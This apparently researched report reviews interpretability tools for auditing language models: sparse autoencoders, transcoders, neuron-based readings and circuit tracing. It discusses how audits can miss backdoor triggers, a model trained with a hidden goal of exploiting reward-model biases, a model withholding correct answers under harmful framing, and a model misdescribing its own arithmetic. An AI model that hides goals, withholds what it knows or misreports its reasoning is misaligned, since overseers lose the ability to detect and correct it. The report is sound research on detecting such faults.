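The number of latents in an SAE is a poor guide to how many concepts it covers. The third SAE had eight times as many latents as the second, but only about four times as many live ones. Some of the additional latents covered new concepts, such as earthquakes, while others split an existing concept, such as San Francisco, into finer ones.

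Templeton and colleagues measured coverage directly by giving the model a phrase naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and taking the five latents most active on the last token. Claude wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. When asked, Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

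Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often the concept appeared in the training text. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). A concept had about an even chance of having its own latent if it appeared roughly once in every N tokens, where N is the number of live latents. By this rule, an SAE would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The researchers thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of finding every feature, and they expected finding them all to take more compute than training Claude did.

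This rule is a problem for audits, which often look for rare things. The phrase that triggers a backdoor may almost never appear in ordinary text, so an SAE trained on ordinary text will probably have no latent for it. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet also weren't trained on any text in the question-and-answer format Claude uses with customers.

A missing latent does not prove that the information is missing from the reconstruction, because other latents can combine to represent it. Latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", for example, would together pick out New York City. A concept that counts as covered may also have a latent that activates on unrelated text. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming latents after the text that activates them most strongly. According to this critique, most of the text that activates the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent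 has nothing to do with the bridge.

Gao and colleagues tried a similar test with 61 sets of labelled examples, on subjects such as sentiment and language. For each set, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the label. Scores generally improved as the total number of latents increased, but Gao and colleagues pointed out that the test relies on researchers already knowing which features a model ought to have.

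Outsiders could not repeat either of these large runs because GPT-4 and Claude are closed models, but Google later published suites of SAEs for its open Gemma models. The second suite, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December 2025, also includes transcoders. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* explains that a transcoder is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. Its error therefore measures how much of a computation it misses, while an SAE's error measures how much of a stored activation it misses. The new suite covers more layers than the 2024 runs did, but its largest SAEs have about a million latents, so it probably covers fewer rare concepts.

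### Why a bigger dictionary may not close the gap

Gao and colleagues found signs that a company could not eliminate an SAE's error just by spending more to add latents. They fitted a formula that predicts the error from the number of latents and the number allowed to be active at once. The formula fitted the data much better when they included a constant error that extra latents cannot reduce. This constant is about 20% of the variance with 32 active latents and about 18% with 128. Larger models in the GPT-4 family also needed larger SAEs to reach the same error.

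The formula cannot hold for dictionaries of every size, because an infinitely large one could contain a separate latent for every possible activation and reconstruct them all perfectly. Gao and colleagues warn that such a dictionary would explain nothing.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the error itself. They used open SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 247,000 activations. For each SAE they looked for a fixed table of weights B that predicts the error from the activation:

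x − x̂ = B·x + remainder

They called the part of the error that B predicts "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error". Suppose an SAE always ignores the third number of a three-number activation. Its error is (0, 0, x₃), which a fixed table predicts perfectly. This kind of linear error suggests that the dictionary lacks latents for certain directions, which a bigger dictionary might supply. Nonlinear error depends on the activation in a more complicated way.

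The table predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, but in the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed about the same size when the number of active latents was fixed. If that trend continues, a bigger dictionary will not change the nonlinear error. The researchers also projected that some linear error would remain at very large dictionary sizes. Larger SAEs mostly did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones, which again suggests that size was not the main obstacle.

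Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each kind of error to test whether the two differ. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the other, and labels for its latents were about five percentage points less accurate. These small gaps are weak evidence on their own that nonlinear error consists of something other than undiscovered features. The stronger evidence is that nonlinear error did not shrink as dictionaries grew. Both kinds of error worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so nonlinear error was not harmless noise.

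A slower, more thorough search for the right latents reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Allowing more latents to be active reduced the nonlinear error but made the description less readable. The nonlinear error also fell somewhat as dictionaries grew in some layers outside the middle. So the finding is a trend in a few layers of models with up to 9 billion parameters, and a different kind of SAE might not follow it. Engels and colleagues concluded that there was room to make SAEs "better, not just bigger".

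### Why a small unexplained part matters

Variance explained and loss recovered are averages over ordinary text, so rare behavior barely affects them, and an SAE can score very well while missing the one thing the auditor is looking for. For example, a backdoor might activate once in a million tokens and give one particular word a probability of 90%. If the SAE's reconstruction erases the backdoor and the probability falls to 0.01%, the loss on that token rises by about 9, but the average loss over a million tokens rises by only 0.000009.

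The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct also seems to contain real information. Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors damaged a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size did. According to Engels and colleagues, follow-up studies found no such difference between the errors and changes that pointed from one real activation towards another. This suggests that an SAE's error affects the model about as much as a change in what the text is about. Attribution graphs show this part as "error nodes", which have no labels.

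### The case for reading neurons directly

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed unreadable, but in 2026 several of them argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Neurons have one clear advantage for coverage, which is that an MLP's output is exactly the sum of what its neurons contribute, so a description in terms of neurons has no reconstruction error. An auditor still has to ask how many neurons have a correct description, and whether those descriptions explain what the model does.

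*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with SAE latents on a grammar test in which Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the right form of a verb, such as "are" after "The parents". The researchers ranked the neurons by their influence on the choice, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, which is about as few as with SAE latents.

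Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because the comparisons measured the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed. Measuring the neurons before this step made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with SAEs. Arora and colleagues also found neurons for the intermediate step in questions about state capitals, and steering these neurons changed the answer. But both kinds of task are short and have a known structure, and each grammar task had only 40 held-out sentence pairs.

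In October 2026, Nick Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition, which he now thinks he and others misread. One well-known example was a circuit in InceptionV1, an image model, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. He also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with modern improvements to its architecture. In the last layer, 99% to 100% of the new version's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none of the original's.

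He made similar estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open language model, by counting neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation). Roughly 90% of poles had one main role, about 7% had two related roles, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. He thinks most apparent exceptions arise because a neuron's role expands during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters.

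Cammarata describes these audits as preliminary and the figures as rough. The result depends on what counts as one job and on how many of a neuron's weak activations the analyst includes, since ignoring them leaves fewer meanings to account for. His essay is good evidence that researchers dismissed neurons too quickly, but much weaker evidence for the 90% figure.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, reported more detailed experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied. Given such a description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron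 from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

The 95% figure makes the results sound better than they would be in practice. If a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the second model wrongly accepts 5% of the other passages, the second model would accept about 50 wrong passages for every right one. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons do have unrelated meanings.

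Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" when the text concerns either the Gospel writer or the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An analyst who saw only the input texts might think the neuron had two unrelated meanings. In their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers did, but they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models.

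### Objections to the neuron results

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from a single model. The post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026) reports a test of 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test measured how many neurons each model has to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed on each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

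The post also criticises how Goodfire counted. The Qwen model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from about 8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the models sort tokens between experts. The post shows that the amount of material to read grows with the model, but it does not test Cammarata's 90% estimate. A large model could need many neurons even if each had a single clear meaning.

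*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that neurons in AlexNet, an early image model, give explanations that are less complete and harder to understand than those given by the model's main directions of variation. But Cammarata's experiment with InceptionV1 supports the idea that newer architectures are tidier, so the AlexNet result is weak evidence about a modern language model.

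*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen. But descriptions based on ordinary text may not hold in the unfamiliar situations that worry an auditor most. The post adds that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the methods would work on models whose architecture is secret.

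### From labelled neurons to explained behaviour

Even a nearly complete set of labels can leave thousands of neurons unexplained on each token. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model needs about 187,000 neurons per token by inneratom-ai's measure. Cammarata estimates that 2% to 4% of poles in a larger Qwen3 model are not understood. If the same share applied to the smaller model's neurons, between 3,700 and 7,500 unexplained neurons would contribute to each token. Nobody knows whether they matter more or less than the rest.

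The labelled neurons would not explain the output by themselves either. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. To explain one answer, an analyst has to work out how thousands of contributions combine, including some that work against each other. Neuron labels also leave out attention, and they may not distinguish a model that is lying from one that is describing a liar.

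To interpret a result that finds no faults, an auditor needs to know what share of hidden faults the tool catches, and no coverage figure can provide that. An SAE that explains 90% of the variance does not necessarily catch 90% of hidden faults, because faults need not be spread across activations in proportion to variance. Low coverage is easier to interpret. If a model clearly represents a concept but the SAE has no latent for it, the auditor can conclude nothing from the lack of an alarm about that concept. An auditor can check for such gaps in advance by listing the concepts the audit depends on and confirming that the tool responds to known examples of each, much as Templeton and colleagues did with London boroughs.

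## Case studies by circuit tracing: one prompt at a time, and the labour each takes

Circuit tracing is an attempt to work out how a model's latents combine to produce an answer, one prompt at a time. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used it to study about ten behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used the prompt described earlier, about the capital of the state containing Dallas, to find out whether the model works out that Dallas is in Texas or has memorised the answer, "Austin".

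### Building the graph

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates what the model's MLPs add to the residual stream. Write xₖ for the residual stream at layer k. The transcoder computes:

Latents at layer k: aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖ·xₖ)

Imitation of the MLP at layer k: ŷₖ = D₁→ₖ·a₁ + D₂→ₖ·a₂ + … + Dₖ→ₖ·aₖ

E and D are tables of weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Training is much like an SAE's, except that the target is the real MLPs' output at every layer. Ameisen and colleagues trained versions with up to 30 million latents for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

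A latent in a cross-layer transcoder can write to its own layer and every later one, which makes the graphs shorter. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven latents that all stood for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer version collapsed them into latents at the first layer. This shortening can also hide real interactions, since only the longer graph showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other.

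The replacement model is the original model with all its MLPs replaced by the transcoder. In a small research model with 18 layers, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence, so the rate on ordinary text is probably higher. The transcoder for Haiku was less accurate, with a normalised reconstruction error of about 22%, compared with 11.5% for the small model.

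The copy's output differs from the original's too often for the copy to be a reliable guide, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one. They hold these patterns fixed in the copy, along with the factors that rescale the residual stream. Then they add a correction for the transcoder's error at each layer and position. These corrections are the error nodes mentioned earlier, and they have no incoming connections. The corrected copy always gives the original's exact output, but only because the researchers have added back the difference, so the match is not evidence that the two reach the answer in the same way.

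With attention and rescaling fixed, the input to each latent is a plain sum. The contribution of a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

and the contributions to t add up to its total input. Here is how the sum might look for a latent that makes the model say "Austin":

| Source (invented numbers) | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" latents | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
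| "say a capital" latents | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" latents | 2 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Error nodes | | | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 4.0 |

In this example, half of the input comes from "Texas", and an eighth comes from error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

The full set of contributions is the attribution graph. Even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so the researchers prune those that have little influence on the output. The stricter the pruning, the less the graph explains. Ameisen and colleagues measured this with a completeness score, which is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from parts still in the graph. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, they got:

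| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

### Grouping the latents and testing the story

An analyst then labels each remaining latent and groups latents with similar roles into supernodes. In the Dallas graph, one latent in the "Texas" group responds to text about law and government in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues grouped it with the others because only the Texas part of its meaning matters for this prompt. These groupings depend on judgement. In another graph, Ameisen and colleagues put a latent into the "Michael Jordan" group even though it responds more strongly to the word "synergy". They did not measure the quality of their groups and left readers to decide whether the groups made sense.

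The finished diagram for the Dallas prompt has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "capital" to "say a capital", and both lead to "say Austin". It also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model does two-step reasoning alongside a shortcut.

The diagram so far describes the corrected copy, so the researchers tested it on the original model by setting each group's activation to a negative multiple of its normal value. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model produce words that were not capitals. For the earlier swap that changed the answer to "Sacramento", they took the California latents from the graph for a second prompt, about Oakland. Some swaps to places that are not US states needed a stronger intervention.

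Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring these effects, which guards against fitting the explanation to the results. Other parts of the procedure make the test easier to pass. The method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so some effects on earlier latents match the graph automatically. Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. The change in the model's answer is better evidence because it does not depend on the transcoder.

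In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues removed individual latents and compared the effects on later latents with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked all the effects correctly. The predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change and much worse many layers later. The graphs are therefore most reliable over short steps, but an auditor usually wants to trace the whole route from prompt to answer.

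### How often it works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They drew their published examples from that quarter and call them a biased sample. They write that even in these cases, the findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The failures matter for audits because they are more likely on unusual prompts. In one case, a user asked in scrambled spelling and capitals for malware that searches for passwords, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace the cause of the refusal.

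Graphs also leave out inactive latents by default, although a model may give an answer because a latent was switched off. When Claude 3.5 Haiku recognises a famous name, it suppresses "can't answer" latents that are normally active. To find them, the researchers had to compare prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

A failure to find a mechanism is hard to interpret. In about half of the poems they studied, Lindsey and colleagues found latents for a rhyming word active before the model began the line. They could not tell whether the model plans only some of its rhymes or whether the transcoder lacked latents for the other words. Similarly, an auditor who found no plan to deceive could not tell whether the model had none or the transcoder had missed it.

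Suppose an auditor traces one prompt on which any hidden fault would be active. Suppose also, generously, that the auditor always spots the fault when the graph is readable, which it is for a quarter of prompts. With the 10% starting chance of a fault and the 5% false alarm rate used earlier, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault to about 8%. Lindsey and colleagues reached a similar judgement without calculating it, writing that if their methods found no problem, this would justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous.

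Positive findings are more useful than negative ones. One well-tested example is enough to show, for instance, that a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 to get 95. The graph shows one path that estimates the sum and another that works out the last digit, but when asked how it got the answer, the model describes carrying the one.

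Lindsey and colleagues also traced a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One latent that represented these biases was active on all 100 short prompts in chat format, but on only one of them without that format. The model tended to add a second, self-referential rhyme to its poems, and inhibiting the bias latents cut the probability of that rhyme from about 48% to 12%. This is good causal evidence that the hidden goal affected the model's answers in ordinary conversations. But the researchers already knew about the goal, so the study cannot show how often the method would find an unknown one.

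The same model also recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient. The bias latents contributed to that answer, but most of the influence came from other paths, apparently because training had separately taught the model to add chocolate to recipes. An auditor who had traced only the poem might have wrongly concluded that the hidden goal was the main cause here too.

### From one prompt to all prompts

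An attribution graph includes the attention patterns and errors from a single prompt. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, calls such graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

Similar behaviour may not involve the same latents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". Although many latents promote that word, none was active on all twelve.

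Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* shows how a graph from a single prompt can mislead. Its researchers gave GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which should be completed with a later year. Earlier research had found neurons in this model that favour years after the starting year and suppress those before it. Goodfire picked the most influential latents from the prompt's graph and tested them on about 100 other starting years. One promoted years above a roughly fixed cutoff, whatever the starting year, so it could favour 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another contributed only when the war began between 1706 and 1714. An analyst with only the original graph could have mistaken either latent for a general "greater than" mechanism.

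The transcoder can also make a general method look like a list of special cases. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. The graphs for addition instead show "lookup table" latents, such as one that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. The joint review suggests that transcoders can break up such geometric structures because their training rewards preserving information but not its geometry.

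To make a claim about all prompts, a researcher could try to read the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found most of the weights between latents hard to understand. Millions of latents share the residual stream, so many pairs have strong weights even though the latents are never active together. Filtering by how often latents are active together removes many of these misleading weights, but it can also remove cases where one latent consistently switches another off. The approach worked best on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, where the researchers could check all 10,000 problems.

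An auditor cannot test every prompt that a broader claim covers, so they would have to test a sample. If an intermediate "state" step appeared and had the predicted effect on all 300 randomly chosen questions about capitals, the auditor could use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that the exception rate for questions of that form is below about 1%. That conclusion would not cover questions in other forms or a chain of reasoning thousands of words long.

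### What frozen attention hides

The graphs don't show why the model attends to one part of the prompt rather than another, and in some cases that is what needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph for its answer, "B", showed little more than a latent for text that follows "(b)". It omitted the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct.

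Later work partly fills this gap by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of latents. The score that position i gives to an earlier position j is

score(i, j) = (Q·xᵢ) · (K·xⱼ)

where Q and K are tables of weights belonging to one attention head, the unit that computes one attention pattern. If xᵢ and xⱼ are each written as a sum of latents plus an error, the score becomes a sum over pairs, with one latent from each position. A positive pair raises the attention and a negative one lowers it. With 200 active latents at each position, one score has 40,000 such pairs, so researchers still have to pick out the important ones.

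Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* to study how a model withholds correct answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-option questions, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they put a statement of harmful intent before each one.

They considered three explanations. The first was that the harmful framing changed which answer the model took to be correct. But in about 93% of cases, latents for "correct answer" were still more active on the right option. The second was that the model selected the right option and a later layer reversed the choice. This did not fit either, because the attention heads that normally pick out the right answer no longer attended to it reliably.

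The third explanation was that refusal latents interfered with those heads. Normally, "correct answer" latents on the right option pair positively with latents at the end of the prompt that signal the need for an answer. Under harmful framing, latents that detect harm also paired negatively with a latent for refusing and offering an alternative, which made the two options harder to distinguish. Steering against the refusal latent returned accuracy to 93%.

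An accuracy of 48.1% is close to chance with two options. A model that reliably recognised the right answer and chose the other would score near zero. The result therefore fits better with refusal disrupting the selection of an answer than with the model carefully picking a wrong one.

Steering against refusal might have restored the answers only by making the model more compliant overall. To check this, Goel and colleagues steered only what some middle-layer attention heads read from the refusal latent, and got the same improvement. Other results fit their explanation less well. Weakening the harm latent on the correct option did not consistently restore the answers, while strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Part of the interaction also came from reconstruction error, which they could not label. They asked readers to treat the work as preliminary, like results shared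 at a lab meeting.

This study tested one mechanism on 129 questions, so it supports a broader claim than a single graph does. It is also relevant to testing models for dangerous knowledge, because a model that answers this way appears to know less than it does. But the researchers started from a known behaviour and a short list of hypotheses, so the method did not discover the withholding.

### Hours per graph

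In 2025, Anthropic estimated that understanding one circuit takes "a few hours of human effort", even for a prompt of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that a trained analyst can often see the key mechanisms within ten minutes and the overall picture within one to two hours, but that testing can take longer.

Suppose an auditor traces 1,000 prompts at two hours each. That takes 2,000 hours, or about one working year for one person (50 weeks of 40 hours). If a quarter of the graphs are useful, the auditor ends the year with about 250 useful graphs, or one for every eight hours of work. This estimate excludes training the transcoder and any lengthy follow-up tests.

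Each graph also explains the choice of only one token. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before it acts, tracing them all at two hours each would take five working years, and the later graphs would be larger because the prompt grows with every token. In practice an analyst would trace only the choices that seem to matter, but would have to pick them before seeing their graphs.

### Open tools and replications

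Outsiders can now build graphs for small open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free software library and a website where users can make and share graphs, starting with models of one and two billion parameters. By the time of the joint review, users had made more than 7,000 graphs on the site. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) report in *circuit-tracer* that the library handles models of up to 14 billion parameters. Users still have to label and group the latents themselves.

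Several groups have repeated the method. Goodfire's replacement model matched GPT-2 Small's next token 59% of the time, similar to Anthropic's result on its 18-layer model. The joint review found that replications generally produced sensible graphs, though with missing pieces. It also found that the mechanisms in small models were often less interesting than those in Haiku. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that also processes images, and again relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

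These replications show that the technique works outside Anthropic, but they do not let outsiders check the findings about Claude, because the library needs a model's weights and transcoders trained on that model. Training transcoders also takes a lot of computing resources. The joint review estimates that storing one small Llama model's activations for a billion tokens of text would take more than 130 terabytes, although researchers can avoid this by storing only a small part at a time.

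### Handing the reading to language models

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues tried to group latents automatically but found no method good enough. Since then, several teams have had some success, mostly on the same question about state capitals. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) groups latents by how they respond to related prompts written by a language model.

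*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated more of the process, using the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B instead of a transcoder. The system records which words in the prompt activate each neuron and which possible next words that neuron promotes. It groups neurons with similar records, and a language model writes candidate descriptions of each group. Another model tries to predict the group's behaviour from each description, and the system keeps the one that gives the best predictions.

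On eight groups of neurons from the Dallas prompt, automatic descriptions of what activates a group scored 0.77, compared with 0.78 for a human expert's. Automatic descriptions of a group's effect on the output scored 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the expert's. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the automatic system, because it kept the best of 20 attempts and a language model did the scoring.

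The system also found a "Dallas Texas" group without human help, although a person had to choose the number of groups, which was 64 for this task. Switching off the "Dallas Texas" group cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

Arora and colleagues then tried a problem closer to an audit, using a prompt that in 28% of their samples led the model to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. Switching off a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate to 88%, as the label would suggest, although about a fifth of the answers became incoherent. But switching off a group labelled "medication safety deflection" lowered the rate to zero, so an auditor who relied on the label alone would have got that group's role backwards.

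Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, took a simpler approach, giving a language model the descriptions of all the latents in a graph and asking it to sort them into groups. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and about 60 cents for a larger one. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the automatic groups were about as easy to interpret as the human ones in tests that a language model scored.

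They also ran 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. The system found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of them. In two others, the relevant latents were in the graph but the system missed them. Suppressing the groups it found lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying them raised it. This is better evidence of a general mechanism than one hand-made graph, though it covers a small model and one type of question. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about. The system also ignores where each latent is in the model and how the latents influence one another, which are the main things a human analyst follows.

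Finally, Patel and colleagues searched for surprises by building and labelling graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia. They had a language model rate how interesting each was, then read the top ten themselves. Two seemed worth reporting. In one, the text said a highway begins to follow "the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Latents for rivers were already active, although the text had not mentioned water, and the model's further output included "Fork of the Flathead River".

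At about 5 cents a graph, labelling all 1,000 automatically would cost around $50, while labelling them by hand would take a working year. Auditors could therefore search for leads among far more prompts than people could read. However, the researchers read only ten of the graphs, so nobody knows how many of the other 990 contained something important. To estimate what the search missed, an auditor would have to plant known mechanisms among the prompts and count how many reach the top ten, or have people read a random sample of the rejected graphs, at an hour or two each.

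## Tests with a known answer: artificial data and random networks

Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so researchers cannot check an SAE's dictionary against one. But they can test the method on cases where they know the answer. Some build artificial data or tiny networks whose contents they choose. Others use networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, so any learned concept a tool seems to find in them is a false positive.

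### Recovering planted features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and treated them as the true features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of these features at varying strengths. They trained four types of SAE on the data, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once, so both settings matched the data.

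The types differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. TopK keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring latents for each activation. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some activations can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka arranges its latents in a hierarchy.

To score an SAE, the researchers compared each true feature with the latent closest to it in direction. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for ones at right angles. When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them.

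In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The most common feature contributes about 20,000 times as much squared error over the data set as the rarest, so learning the rarest one does little to reduce the training loss.

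Korznikov and colleagues also used SynthSAEBench, another artificial data set, in which some features tend to occur together. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others. The others still explained 77% to 84% of the variance.

### SAEs with randomly fixed parts

For real activations, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that could learn only in part:

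- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions stay at random values, but the encoder learns when each latent should be active.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine which texts excite each latent, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the directions.

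If these versions score as well as ordinary SAEs, a high score cannot show that an SAE has learned the model's features. The probing test picks the one latent that best separates two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and uses it to classify new examples. Guessing would score 0.50. In the editing test, researchers swap latent values to change one fact in the model's answers without changing related facts. For example, they try to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French. The score averages success at changing the one fact and at preserving the others.

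| BatchTopK SAE, middle layer of Gemma 2 2B | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automatic labels for 200 latents from each SAE predicted the latents' activity with an accuracy of 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen SAE. Guessing would score 0.50.

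Korznikov and colleagues write that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, which is a little too strong. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The baselines also learn more than their names suggest, because labels and probes depend on when a latent is active, and the encoder can still learn that when the decoder is frozen. A similarity of 0.8 also allows a learned component 0.6 times as long as the whole direction (√(1 − 0.8²)).

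But when the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which limits the learned component to about 0.31, the SAE still scored 0.64 on probing and 0.68 on editing. So their main conclusion holds. An SAE can score well on these tests without having found the model's features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs.

In a dictionary of 73,728 latents, the size used in the probing experiment, some will track almost any concept by chance. An auditor who searched it for the latent that best predicts deception would probably find a fairly good one even if the encoder were random. Running the same search on a frozen SAE would show how much of that latent's score comes from the size of the dictionary.

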